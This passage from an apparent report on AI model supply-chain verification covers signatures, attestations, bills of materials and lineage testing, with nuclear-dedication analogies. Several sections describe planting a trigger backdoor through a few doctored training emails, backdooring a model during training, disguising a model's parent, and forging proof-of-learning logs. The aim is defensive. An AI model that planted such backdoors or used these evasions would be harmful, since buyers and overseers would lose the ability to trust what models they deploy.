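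How well a plant can choose critical characteristics depends on what it knows about the part. EPRI contrasts firms that hold the full design information with those that must work out the properties of a "black box" through research and reverse engineering. The NRC's 2017 guide warns that plants have had difficulty using reverse engineering to identify which design properties matter in a replacement part. A plant may correctly measure every characteristic on its list but have left out one that matters.

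Appendix B may become less demanding. *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the NRC proposed an optional alternative with performance-based quality criteria and, where appropriate, no NRC oversight of suppliers. The law defines dedication by its equivalence to Appendix B, so a plant that chose a lighter standard might eventually need less evidence for ordinary parts too.

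### Why software needed another kind of evidence

According to EPRI's 1996 guideline, dedication had worked very well for mechanical and electrical equipment but was not designed with software in mind. Most problems with digital devices arose because plants treated them as black boxes and did not understand them well enough to predict their behavior.

Suppose the supplier replaces its relay with a digital one that tracks milliseconds with a 32-bit counter. The counter returns to zero after 49.7 days, and if the programmer did not allow for this, the relay may ignore a signal at that moment. The plant could test the relay every hour for a month and get perfect results. Somebody who read the program, or the supplier's list of reported faults, might find the mistake in an afternoon.

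Spare relays give little protection against such a mistake. If two mechanical relays each fail independently once in a thousand demands, both will fail on the same demand about once in a million demands. But two digital relays that run the same faulty program and started at the same time will reach the end of their counters together. EPRI called this kind of failure, where one software error disables several redundant systems at once, the most notable concern about digital equipment.

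EPRI's guideline therefore added a third class of critical characteristics, *dependability*, to the physical and performance ones. Dependability includes reliability, safety, availability and maintainability. NRC's draft *Dedication of Commercial-Grade Digital Instrumentation and Control Items* (2022) describes these as attributes that are difficult to verify "through testing or inspection alone" and that depend heavily on how the maker produced the device or software.

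A plant usually judges dependability by surveying the supplier's development process and studying the product's operating history. It also examines design features such as self-checks and *watchdog timers*, which trigger a safe action if a program stops responding. EPRI considers it particularly important for engineers to identify requirements for unused, unintended and prohibited functions, as well as for the intended job. The email firm's sixth claim, that its adapter does nothing harmful outside the specification, concerns the same kinds of functions.

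A supplier with a good process still has to test. In a document on digital safety systems, the NRC recommends combining different types of evidence so that each can fill gaps in the others, and it rejects relying on testing alone or process audits alone.

### Accepting someone else's certificate

A proper survey needs people who understand the device, its software and the plant, and two survey teams may reach different conclusions. Many manufacturers already pay for a similar examination so they can sell to other industries. They obtain certificates under IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety equipment that sets four *safety integrity levels*. For a function that operates only occasionally, level 2 means fewer than one failure in a hundred demands, and level 3 means fewer than one in a thousand. The certifying company examines the design, the software, the manufacturing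 controls and the record of failures in use.

The NRC issued its final guidance on these certificates, Regulatory Guide 1.250, in November 2022. It endorses an industry method that lets a plant rely on a certificate instead of surveying the supplier itself. The certificate is evidence only of dependability, so the plant must still verify the part's physical and performance characteristics.

The August draft attached several conditions. The certifier must hold accreditation under an international agreement, since some companies sell certificates without it. Someone acting for the plants must observe the certifier's work every three years. Plants may share the cost, but each remains responsible for the result. Because the NRC staff were concerned about counterfeits, a plant should also check every certificate with the company that issued it, much as an airline can check a release certificate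 with the manufacturer.

Observing the certifier makes an empty approval like AOG's less likely, although a visit every three years covers only a small part of its work. The NRC staff based their confidence on a review of the standards and on watching the American accreditor assess one certifier, exida, in 2021. They also cited nuclear industry studies in which certified devices appeared to have few failures and design flaws. This evidence is respectable, but much of it comes from an industry that would save money if certificates were accepted.

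### Parts that nobody can dedicate

Not every part can be dedicated. The definition of a commercial-grade item in § 21.3 excludes items that need inspections during design and manufacture to find and correct defects, meaning that one or more critical characteristics "cannot be verified". For example, a manufacturer might make a weld deep inside a valve and then cover it with another layer of metal. If nobody inspected the weld before it was covered, and no later test can reach it, the plant has to buy a valve made under Appendix B.

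Federal purchasing rules make a similar distinction for ordinary contracts. Under *46.203 Criteria for use of contract quality requirements*, simple measurements of the finished article are enough for noncomplex items. Complex items have qualities "not wholly visible in the end item", so the supplier must establish them progressively through controls during purchasing, manufacture and assembly.

The NRC plainly does not apply the exclusion to all software, although a strict reading might, since no test of the finished product fully verifies dependability. Under an NRC inspection procedure, dedicators should identify characteristics they can't effectively verify after delivery, so that they can verify them during manufacture. In practice, the exclusion seems to depend on whether the buyer, or somebody the buyer has reason to trust, can get adequate evidence about the process. If not, no number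 of tests on the finished part can make up for the missing evidence. The military clause has no such exclusion, so a contractor may use a chip of unknown origin in a missile as long as the contractor meets the duties to notify, inspect, test and authenticate.

### Is a model more like a resistor or a program?

Anyone with a meter can check a resistor's value in ohms. Some properties of model weights are almost as easy to measure, while others, like dependability, are harder to measure. The email firm's adapter has both kinds of property.

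| Property of the adapter | Closest counterpart | How the firm could verify it |
|---|---|---|
| It fits the base model | Resistor's value | Load it and run it |
| It sorts an email in under a second | Resistor's value | Time it on the firm's own server |
| It sorts ordinary English emails correctly | Mostly a resistor's value | Test a sample of the firm's recent mail |
| It recognises rare reports of electric shocks | Partly dependability | Write extra test emails and examine the training examples |
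| It has no hidden trigger | Dependability | Combine tests with evidence about who trained it and how |
| Its author removed customers' names before training | A step in manufacture | Inspect the data and the process |

An adapter's average accuracy is less stable than a resistor's value because it depends on both the adapter and the emails the firm receives. If the firm starts selling ovens as well as kettles, its customers will write different emails and the measured accuracy may no longer apply. But while the emails stay much the same, testing the adapter on a sample of them gives the firm direct evidence of its accuracy, and knowing who made the adapter adds little.

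Identical copies of a model share every fault, as the digital relays do. If a bank, a hospital and the kitchen-appliance firm all build on one base model, an unusual phrase that causes an error at one may cause errors at all three. Running a second copy would not protect any of them.

The comparison with dependability has a more serious weakness. A survey of a software supplier is useful because engineers have long experience of how practices such as independent review affect the number of faults. There is much less evidence about how training practices affect a model's behavior. An auditor could confirm that a developer filtered its data, recorded each training run and tested the result, and still be unable to predict how the model would behave on inputs unlike any it was tested on. An IEC 61508-style certificate for model training would therefore deserve less confidence than one for a relay,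 at least until somebody showed that certified models fail less often.

Operating history is also hard to use as evidence for an adapter. EPRI's approach gives credit for a mature product with a record of use, but a buyer can't learn from a hub's download count how many people used the adapter, for what tasks, or how often it failed. If the author uploads a new version, the old version's record is weaker evidence of how the new one will perform.

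Under the nuclear standard, the firm would have to reject the stranger's adapter for any job in which the absence of a hidden trigger was a critical characteristic, unless it could get adequate evidence about how the stranger had trained the adapter. It could also change the job so that this characteristic mattered less. The NRC's document on digital systems calls for different protective measures, independent of the software, where designers can't make the required safety case for complex software. The email firm could search for words such as "shock", "smoke" and "burning" and send a copy of every matching email to a human, even if the adapter had filed it under refunds. The search would do nothing about the customers' names, though, because no safeguard around the adapter can change what its author trained it on.

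## What does a signature or attestation on a model prove?

A nuclear plant checks a certificate by contacting the company that issued it. Programmers have built tools that automate this sort of check for software, and since 2025 several AI companies have used them on their models. The tools build on one another, starting with the hash.

### From a hash to a build record

SHA-256, the most common way to calculate a hash, turns a file of any size into a 64-character string. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that gives the same string. But comparing hashes is not enough by itself, because an intruder who can replace a file on a web page can usually also replace the hash listed beside it.

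A digital signature is harder to replace. The author creates two linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret, then uses the secret key to turn the file's hash into a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that signature, but nobody can make a new one without the secret key. Once the firm has the right public key, it can use that key to check every later release.

To rely on a signature, the firm has to find out whose key it holds, and a thief who copies a secret key from a laptop may keep using it for years. Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software, avoids long-lived keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains how this works for a model. The signer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links the account to a new key. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model. The account may belong to a person or to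 an automated process, such as a company's training system.

Sigstore also enters the signature and certificate in a *transparency log*, a public record that nobody can alter without leaving evidence. People can then verify a signature long after its certificate has expired, because the log shows that the certificate was valid at the time of signing. If a rogue employee signs a model in the company's name, the company can find the entry, but only if someone checks the log.

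A signature shows who released a file but not how they made it. An *attestation* is a signed statement about how somebody made or checked a file. Attestations usually use a format called in-toto, which pairs the file's hash with a claim about the file, for example that a particular build service built the file from a particular version of the source code. Because the statement includes the hash, nobody can pass off a genuine attestation as the record of a different file.

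An attestation is only as reliable as the system that produced it. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, or SLSA (pronounced "salsa"), is an industry standard for grading that reliability. The current version, 1.2, has three levels for the way developers turn source code into a finished program:

| Build level | What it requires | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of the build exists | Somebody can easily forge the record |
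| 2 | A hosted build service runs the build and signs the record | One build may tamper with another or steal its credentials |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds and keeps the signing key out of their reach | The service may faithfully build malicious source code |

SLSA version 1.2 also introduced separate levels for source code, which cover matters such as whether a project keeps a full change history and enforces its review rules. SLSA levels don't measure the quality of the code or the honesty of the producer. A company that set out to write spyware could reach Build Level 3 with it. A program's level also doesn't depend on the levels of its components, so a buyer who cares about those has to check each one.

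### What model signing covers

A model normally arrives as a folder. Besides the weights, it may contain configuration files, a tokenizer that splits text into the units the model reads, and a template that arranges a user's message in the form the model expects. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues) describes a format that can cover all of these together, along with datasets. OpenSSF is the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. The signing program lists each file with its hash, then signs the list. It stores the result in a separate file, so the model does not change.

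If a publisher signs only the weights, an attacker can change the template or configuration without invalidating the signature. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) therefore recommends signing the whole bundle.

OpenSSF released the first stable version of its model-signing software in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). The chipmaker NVIDIA began signing every model it publishes in its own catalogue, NGC, in March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF reports that Google has worked with Kaggle, Google's hub for models and datasets, on a prototype that signs models automatically when their authors upload them. IBM signs models in its Granite family but calls the feature experimental.

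Signature checking has lagged behind signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examines KServe, a widely used open-source platform for running models on clusters of computers. When KServe starts a model from ordinary online storage, it downloads whatever files the storage returns, and operators who want to verify a signature have to set that up themselves. Red Hat sells an add-on that can verify signatures for the models an operator selects. The added delay is a poor reason to skip the check, because hashing the files as they arrived added less than 0.1% to delivery time in Kliukovkin's measurements, though hashing them in a separate pass afterwards added up to 53%.

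Ordinary software is not much better, though it has had signatures for far longer. Ryan (2026), in *Package managers have an integrity problem*, tested 25 package managers, the programs developers use to download and install other people's code, against a simulated repository that inserted malicious code into popular packages. With default settings, only two verified every package they downloaded, and only one, the one for the Go language, checked signatures. Six others could check signatures if the developer configured them to.

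### One verification, step by step

Suppose the email firm decides to replace its base model with one of IBM's Granite models. IBM tells users to check that the model's signature came from the identity granite.preview@ibm.com. A single command performs most of the verification, but it combines several checks that establish different things.

1. The firm downloads the model and its signature file. This establishes nothing, because an intruder could have supplied both.
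2. The software hashes every file and compares the results with the signed list. If they match, the files are the ones on the list. The firm still doesn't know who wrote the list.
3. The software checks the signature on the list against the public key in the certificate. This establishes that the holder of the matching secret key signed exactly this list, but the holder could be anyone.
4. The software confirms that Sigstore issued the certificate and that the log entry dates from the certificate's short life. The firm now knows which account the signer had logged in to.
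5. The software compares that account, and the service that vouched for it, with the ones the firm expects. If they match, the firm has established the first two of its six claims: the file came from its stated maker, and nobody has altered it since the maker signed it.

An impostor with a similar-looking address could pass every check before the final comparison. The firm therefore has to get the expected identity from IBM's website or another source that the uploader doesn't control. A passed checksum proves less than a verified signature. NVIDIA's software validates checksums automatically, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes checking the signature as a separate task for the user.

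The firm still does not know whether the other four claims are true: that the model descends from the data IBM describes, that IBM followed its stated process, that the model sorts emails correctly and that it does nothing harmful. It may reasonably give IBM some credit on them because IBM has a reputation to lose and a legal department the firm can contact. A valid signature from the stranger who posted the adapter would justify much less credit. It would show that the same stranger signed versions 1 and 2, which would at least help the firm notice if somebody else took over the account.

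### Lists of ingredients

Unlike a bare signature, an AI bill of materials can name a model's parent, datasets, licence and known limitations in a form that software can search. If every product has one, a company that hears about a faulty base model can search for its hash and find every product that contains it.

In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion items used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. Cesarano and Monperrus note that nobody could list all the models derived from it. With complete bills of materials, investigators could have traced the models trained on the dataset, then the fine-tunes of those models and the products that used them. But if a model's record doesn't name its parent, the search misses that model and everything built on it. If 70% of records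 name the parent and the gaps fall at random, a search through three generations will find only about a third of the affected models (0.7³ ≈ 0.34).

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) examined how much information is available about 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The researchers used an existing tool to generate a bill of materials from each model's public page. The tool scored the bills from 0 to 100, with an average of 54.3 and a high of 68.7. Some 73% of the bills gave a licence, 39% named a dataset, 17% described technical limitations and 10% included a safety assessment. Almost every bill had a description, but only 211 of the descriptions, or 0.2%, were meaningful.

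The average score probably makes the bills look more informative than they are, because 20 of the 100 points are for basic fields, such as the file format's name and a serial number, that every bill had and that give a buyer no information about how the model was made. But the study may also understate what the uploaders disclosed. None of the 97,940 bills had an entry for intended use, although many model pages discuss it, so the tool may have failed to extract it. The researchers acknowledge that the tool's extraction methods may affect which fields appear.

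Even a complete bill may be wrong, because the tool copies what the uploader wrote. If the stranger wrote that the adapter was trained on 60,000 real emails, the bill will repeat the claim, and signing the bill won't make the claim more accurate.

### Valid records on malicious code

In 2020, investigators discovered that attackers had broken into the build system of SolarWinds, an American company that makes network management software. The attackers' program inserted malicious code during each build, after SolarWinds' programmers had written the source code and before the company signed the product. As many as 18,000 customers then received an update with a valid signature. The signature correctly identified SolarWinds as the publisher, but SolarWinds didn't know that the update it had signed contained malicious code.

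A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years helping with xz, a compression tool included in many Linux systems, and became one of its maintainers. In early 2024, Tan released two versions containing hidden code that could give an outsider control of a machine, and signed them with a genuine maintainer's key. Some of the malicious code was in the release files but not in the public source repository, so a build record linking the two might have revealed the discrepancy. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the attack because remote logins were taking about half a second longer than they should.

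Build records are meant to catch at least some attacks of this kind, but in May 2026 attackers published malicious packages with valid build records. They targeted TanStack, a group of open-source libraries for building websites, which developers download from npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. SLSA (2026), an analysis by the standard's maintainers, describes three stages of the attack.

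1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code. An automated job ran the proposed code with the project's own privileges before anyone had approved it.
2. This code planted altered files in a cache, a shared store that speeds up later jobs.
3. TanStack's genuine release job loaded the altered files. Malicious code in them copied the job's temporary login credential from the computer's memory and used it to publish packages.

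The attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages within six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The malware then spread to more than 170 packages from other publishers, including the French AI company Mistral. The attestations on the TanStack packages named the correct repository, release job and build service, so a buyer who checked all three against the expected values would have accepted the packages.

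SLSA's maintainers dispute several reports that the packages had met the standard's Build Level 3. They say that npm's build records meet only Level 2, and that a Level 3 service would have stopped this attack because it must prevent one build from altering another's cache. They have an interest in defending their standard, but their argument seems right, since the attack depended on the shared cache. They concede that Level 3 wouldn't have corrected the faulty setting that let a stranger's code run. If an attacker gets malicious code into a properly isolated build, the service will still issue a valid record for it.

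Both release jobs that published malicious TanStack packages failed because a routine test step detected a problem that the provenance evidence did not reveal. By then, the stolen credential had already been used to publish the packages. SLSA's maintainers suggest that an alert for packages published during failed jobs could have shortened the exposure by hours.

Similar attacks have hit projects other than TanStack. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes an earlier attack on Ultralytics, a company known for image-recognition models. In December 2024, its release system produced malicious packages with valid attestations. In June 2026, attackers did the same with 32 of Red Hat's npm packages, according to *Red Hat npm Packages Compromised, 57 More Follow* (Tech Times, 2026). *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino,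 2026) reported another case in September.

The records still helped investigators. At Ultralytics, the attackers uploaded a later batch of packages with a stolen access token, and those packages had no attestations, so investigators could tell which packages had bypassed the release system. A buyer who insisted on attestations would have avoided the later batch but not the earlier one.

### Why nobody can rebuild a model to check it

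For ordinary software, an independent rebuild from the source code can expose tampering even inside the official build system. This works only if untampered builds always produce identical files, and getting them to do so took years of engineering. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that more than 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a version of Linux, now pass such a test.

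Repeating a training run honestly normally gives different weights, partly because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Graphics processors split long sums among thousands of small units and may combine the parts in a different order each time. Each training step starts from the results of the previous one, so tiny differences grow over millions of steps.

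Cesarano and Monperrus consider an attacker who takes over a company's training computers and produces a model with a backdoor. The company's system signs the model and issues a valid record of the training run. A buyer who could afford to repeat the training on clean computers would get a different hash, but this wouldn't prove tampering, because repeating the training of an honest model would also give a different hash. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that SLSA and in-toto move the point of trust "from the artifact to the attestor" without closing this gap. The buyer has to trust both the signer of the record and the computers it describes.

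The email firm would face this problem even on a small scale. If it had the stranger's 60,000 emails and training script, it could probably retrain the adapter in an afternoon and compare the two adapters' accuracy. But similar scores would not show that the stranger had used only those emails, because two hundred extra examples with a trigger phrase might leave accuracy on ordinary emails unchanged.

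Cesarano and Monperrus propose dividing a model's production into steps and requiring trust only for the steps that nobody can repeat exactly. Converting a file to another format or cleaning a dataset with a fixed program should give the same output every time, so buyers could check these steps by comparing hashes. They would have to rely on a signed account only for the training itself. Special hardware or cryptographic methods might make that account harder to fake.

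Quantisation looks like a good candidate for this approach, and buyers have a strong reason to want it. A model's maker may sign the full-precision weights, but most people who run models on their own computers use a smaller copy made by someone else. That person can sign it too, but the signature doesn't show that the copy was made faithfully from the maker's weights. In August 2026, Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of GGUF files, the popular format for such copies. None recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the conversion under the researchers' rules.

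This result arises partly because the GGUF format has no place to record the computer settings used in the conversion. Liu and Tsai also tried to recreate files from four collections that disclosed most of their inputs. They could not reproduce any of the main 4-bit files from the published information alone. When they supplied two missing details (a setting that affects rounding and, for some models, the precision chosen for each part), they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor. They also found a setting that gave identical files on all the machines they tried, with almost no loss of quality. If makers of quantised copies agreed on such a setting and recorded the rest, others could check the copies in much the same way as Debian's packages. An exact match would still show only that the conversion was honest, and the copy could inherit any backdoor in the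 original weights.

For the steps that nobody can repeat, *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes an automatic gate between the outside world and a company's systems. A supplier would sign claims about the data, code, software versions and settings used to make a model, along with the results of security scans and basic tests, and tie them all to the model's hash. The gate would verify the signatures, scan the files for unsafe code, and admit the model, block it or quarantine it for a person to review. The stranger's adapter, which has no signature or training record, would be quarantined.

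The proposal is sensible, but Tan and colleagues had not tested it when they published. They plan to measure the share of attack steps that trigger at least one of the gate's rules. A gate that quarantined every model without perfect records would score very well on that measure, so their plan to count false alarms on clean models is just as important. They admit that subtle backdoors are "not fully detectable through static analysis alone" (examining the files without running the model) and may require tests designed for the particular job.

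Complete records wouldn't remove this difficulty. Suppose the stranger planted a trigger by adding 200 doctored emails to the training set, then signed a full and accurate account of the work, including the hash of all 60,200 emails. Every signature and hash would pass the gate's checks. To discover the trigger, somebody would have to recognise the doctored emails in the data or happen to test the adapter with the right phrase.

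## Can a supplier's account of a model be checked independently?

Suppose the stranger claims to have trained the email adapter on customer emails but actually used answers copied from another company's model. A signed description would not reveal this, so the firm needs evidence beyond the stranger's own account. It can look for traces of a parent model in the finished model, or ask for training records that an outsider can test.

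### Traces in the weights

Developers normally start training a base model from random numbers, so two models trained separately have unrelated weights even if their designs are identical. A fine-tune starts from its parent's weights and usually changes each of them only slightly. If three of the parent's weights are 0.50, −0.20 and 0.10, the fine-tune's might be 0.51, −0.19 and 0.08. A tester can measure the resemblance with *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for two lists of numbers in the same proportions and close to 0 for long unrelated lists. For these three weights it is 0.999.

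In April 2026, the networking company Cisco released a free tool that automates such comparisons. According to Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit*, the tool first compares the two models' architectures (the number, size and arrangement of their layers). If the result is inconclusive, it compares a sample of the weights directly and calculates four other measures. One of these is based on the geometric relationships among the numbers that represent each word fragment, which tend to survive fine-tuning. The tool combines the results into a score from 0 to 1.

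The tool also compares tokenisers but leaves the result out of its score, because developers often borrow a tokeniser without borrowing any weights. For example, StableLM and Pythia both use GPT-NeoX's tokeniser, though neither descends from the other.

Cisco tested the tool on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models, including difficult cases such as quantised copies and independent reproductions of well-known designs. With a score threshold of 0.70, it classified 107 of the 111 pairs correctly, which is the 96.4% accuracy reported in Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). The article also reports an F1 score of 0.963. This measure reflects both missed relatives and false matches, and with four errors in total, it implies three missed relatives and one false match.

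At an error rate of one false match in 56, scanning a model against the tool's database of about 150 base models would produce two or three false matches. The true number is probably lower, because Cisco deliberately chose hard pairs. In the quick architecture check, Cisco treats identical specifications as enough to call two models related, yet it warns that a configuration file can't show whether anybody copied the weights. A buyer should therefore look at the weight scores as well before accusing a supplier.

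A 2025 dispute showed that the result of a check can depend heavily on the measure used. An anonymous group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of deriving its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. The group measured how widely certain weights in each layer were spread around their average, and reported a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' patterns. Huawei denied building on another company's model. Critics of the analysis said the same measure also gave high scores to pairs of models with no known connection.

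The critics have a serious point, because a measure that reduces millions of weights to one number per layer may pick up similar designs and training recipes as well as copying. The 0.927 figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often unrelated models score as high, and the two sides never agreed on that.

### Comparing answers

A customer who can't access a hosted model's weights can still compare its answers with those of other models. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a statistical test based on this comparison. A customer could use it when a supplier says it trained a model from scratch but the customer suspects the model is a fine-tune of a known base model.

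1. The customer picks a large number of short random prompts with no obvious next word. "To be or not to" would be useless, since nearly every model continues it with "be".
2. The customer sends each prompt to both models and records the first token (a word or word fragment) that each produces. The similarity, μ, is the share of prompts on which the two tokens match.
3. The customer repeats this with several *control models*, which do similar work to the suspected parent but are not ancestors of the supplier's model.
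4. A significance test checks whether the suspected parent's μ is higher than every control model's μ by more than chance would explain.

For each control model i, with T prompts and p as the average of the two similarities, the test statistic is

z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2p(1 − p)/T)

If the supplier's model matches the suspected parent on 520 of 1,000 prompts and the closest control on 400, z is about 5.4, and chance would produce a gap at least that large less than once in ten million tries. If the counts are 415 and 400, z is about 0.7, and chance would produce such a gap about one time in four. Each extra control model adds another opportunity for a fluke, so the test requires stronger evidence as controls are added.

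Nikolić and colleagues tried the method on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, with between 30 million and 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90% to 95% of the parents it identified were correct (precision), and it found 80% to 90% of the real derivations (recall). When the tester already had a particular parent in mind, precision was close to 100%.

Using more prompts raised recall but lowered precision, because the test began to detect faint similarities that had other causes. For example, medical models that two firms train on the same textbooks may give similar answers without sharing any weights. The choice of controls mattered even more. In the more varied of the two collections, precision fell below 10% with only four randomly chosen controls. The Pangu dispute was also about how much similarity to expect between unrelated models.

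### When a parent is hard to find

Either kind of comparison can fail if the developer changes the model enough. Heavy retraining moves the weights further from the parent's and makes the answers less alike. *Distillation*, which trains one model to imitate another's answers, can produce a new network with none of the original's weights. Cisco attributes its tool's four errors to extreme changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into a four-layer model half as wide, or rebuilding a model's vocabulary. It considers these fundamental limits of comparing two models' weights.

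A different problem arises when developers average the weights of two fine-tunes to combine their skills, because the merged model has two parents. When the parent is unknown, the test of Nikolić and colleagues looks for one candidate that matches the model on clearly more prompts than any other. If a merged model matches each of its parents on 45% of prompts, neither stands out, and the test reports no parent. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that finds an unusually similar model, sets it aside and repeats the search until no remaining model stands out. The resulting list should include every true relative at a chosen level of confidence. This method suits merged models better, though a buyer worried about one particular licence may have several models to investigate.

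A dishonest supplier can also disguise a model. Shuffling the neurons in a layer, and rearranging their connections to match, leaves the model's answers unchanged but ruins a position-by-position comparison of weights unless the tester first undoes the shuffle. Comparing answers avoids this problem, but the supplier could alter the answers instead. Nikolić and colleagues did not study suppliers who know about the test and try to evade it, so their recall figure applies to developers who did not try to hide a parent model. A clear match is therefore much better evidence than a failure to find one.

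### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Cursor, an American company that makes an AI coding tool, launched its Composer 2 model on 19 March 2026 without naming the model it was built on. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), Composer 2 scored 61.3 on CursorBench, the company's own set of coding tasks, up from 44.2 for the previous version. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 63.9. Composer 2 cost a tenth as much as Opus per input token.

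A developer debugging Cursor's interface then found the model's internal name, "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast", according to BestHub's *Is Cursor's Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?*. The name suggested that Cursor had taken Kimi K2.5, a model with published weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and trained it further with reinforcement learning ("rl"), which rewards successful attempts at a task. BestHub adds that Moonshot staff found that Composer 2 used the same tokeniser as Kimi, while The Decoder credits Moonshot's staff with the whole discovery. Neither clue was conclusive, since developers share tokenisers and anyone can give a model a misleading name. But Cursor soon confirmed that it had started from Kimi, and a co-founder called the omission "a miss".

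Cursor also said that most of the work was its own. Its head of developer education said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the final model's compute, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). The Decoder describes it as a quarter of the pretraining, which is a narrower claim. Either way, the figure helps explain why Composer 2's scores differed from Kimi's, but it doesn't change the fact that Composer 2 began as Kimi K2.5.

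The benchmark scores remained as good as they had been before the discovery. They had shown that Composer 2 could handle Cursor's coding tasks about as well as much more expensive models, and a customer who cared only about that had lost nothing. Other customers needed to know the lineage:

- Kimi's licence requires products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display Kimi's name prominently. Cursor said its commercial licence ran through Fireworks, a hosting company.
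- If somebody discovers a flaw in Kimi K2.5, Composer 2 may have inherited it.
- Regulated firms worry about inherited censorship. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* gives the example of a model that has to describe risk in the Chinese property sector, which no coding benchmark would cover.
- Some customers may have to follow rules against models from particular countries.

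The last of these has since become more pressing. In November 2026, two US House committees reported that Cursor planned to explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). By then Cursor had also built the next version, Composer 2.5, on Kimi K2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

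A customer probably could not have proved the connection without the leaked name. Composer 2 was available only as a hosted model, so customers could not compare weights. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion weights, some 250 times as many as the largest model that Nikolić and colleagues tested, and heavy additional training like Cursor's makes a parent model harder to detect. As with the forged aircraft certificates, the connection was discovered because someone happened to notice a stray detail.

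Composer 2 had an American publisher, but that was a poor guide to the model's lineage. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* (2026) recommends describing a model's supply chain as a graph of the datasets and models behind it, since a publisher's name identifies only who released it. For Composer 2, the graph would show that the product was built from Moonshot's weights and Cursor's training data.

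### Logs that an outsider can test

A lineage test provides little evidence of what a developer did after copying the base model. One developer might fine-tune it on legitimate emails and another might add a backdoor, and the test would correctly match both results to the same base. An outsider needs records from the training run to check how each developer changed the model.

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes that developers save a model's weights at regular intervals and record which training examples they used between saves. A verifier can then load a saved copy, repeat the next few training steps and compare the resulting weights with the developer's next copy. Rounding differences prevent an exact match, so the verifier accepts any result within a set distance of that copy. To save computing, the verifier repeats only some of the steps, starting with those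 that changed the weights most.

The scheme's main purpose was to settle who had trained a model. Someone who steals the final weights does not have the copies saved during training, and Jia and colleagues argued that faking them would take at least as much computation as honest training.

Other researchers soon found a method that takes less computation and exploits the tolerance for rounding. Suppose the verifier accepts any result within 1 unit, and the thief's invented starting point is 100 units from the stolen weights. The thief records 200 false copies, half a unit apart, along the straight line between them and supplies training examples that hardly move the weights. When the verifier repeats any of these steps, the weights stay almost where they started, about half a unit from the next copy, so the verifier accepts it.

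*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) found that this early attack worked only if the verifier chose lenient settings. It then presented attacks that worked under many settings and needed a fraction of the computation. One weakness was that the verifier checked the largest changes first, which lets a forger control what gets checked. The paper concluded that nobody can design a provably secure version of the scheme without a better theory of how training works. Several of the researchers had worked on the original scheme, which makes this conclusion more persuasive.

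A supplier can also train a model honestly and then lie about the data. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) noticed that models briefly do better on examples they have just seen. They measured this by subtracting the model's error on an example from its average error on unseen examples. The difference should jump just after the point in training where the supplier claims to have used the example, then fade. If it doesn't jump, the supplier may have left the example out. The supplier must also fix the random starting weights and the order of the examples in advance, so that it can't search for another dataset that would produce the same final weights.

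The researchers tested this on GPT-2 and on models from the Pythia family with up to a billion weights. The checks added as little as 1.3% to the computing used for training, although a verifier may also want to repeat a few suspicious steps. The developer has to trust the verifier with its data, code and saved weights. The greater limitation for a buyer is that the checks will almost certainly miss changes to a few training examples. The 200 doctored emails that could plant a trigger in the email adapter make up 0.3% of its training set.

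The method also requires the developer to know the data before training starts. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that this excludes reinforcement learning, where the model's own attempts produce new data during training. The method would therefore not have covered reinforcement learning, an important part of Composer 2's training.

### Repeating a run exactly

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to remove the tolerance that forgers exploit. The developer does the arithmetic at higher precision than the model needs, then rounds the result, which removes nearly all the small differences between processors. A few results are so close to a rounding boundary that two processors might round them in opposite directions. For these, the developer records the direction used, and the auditor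 rounds the same way.

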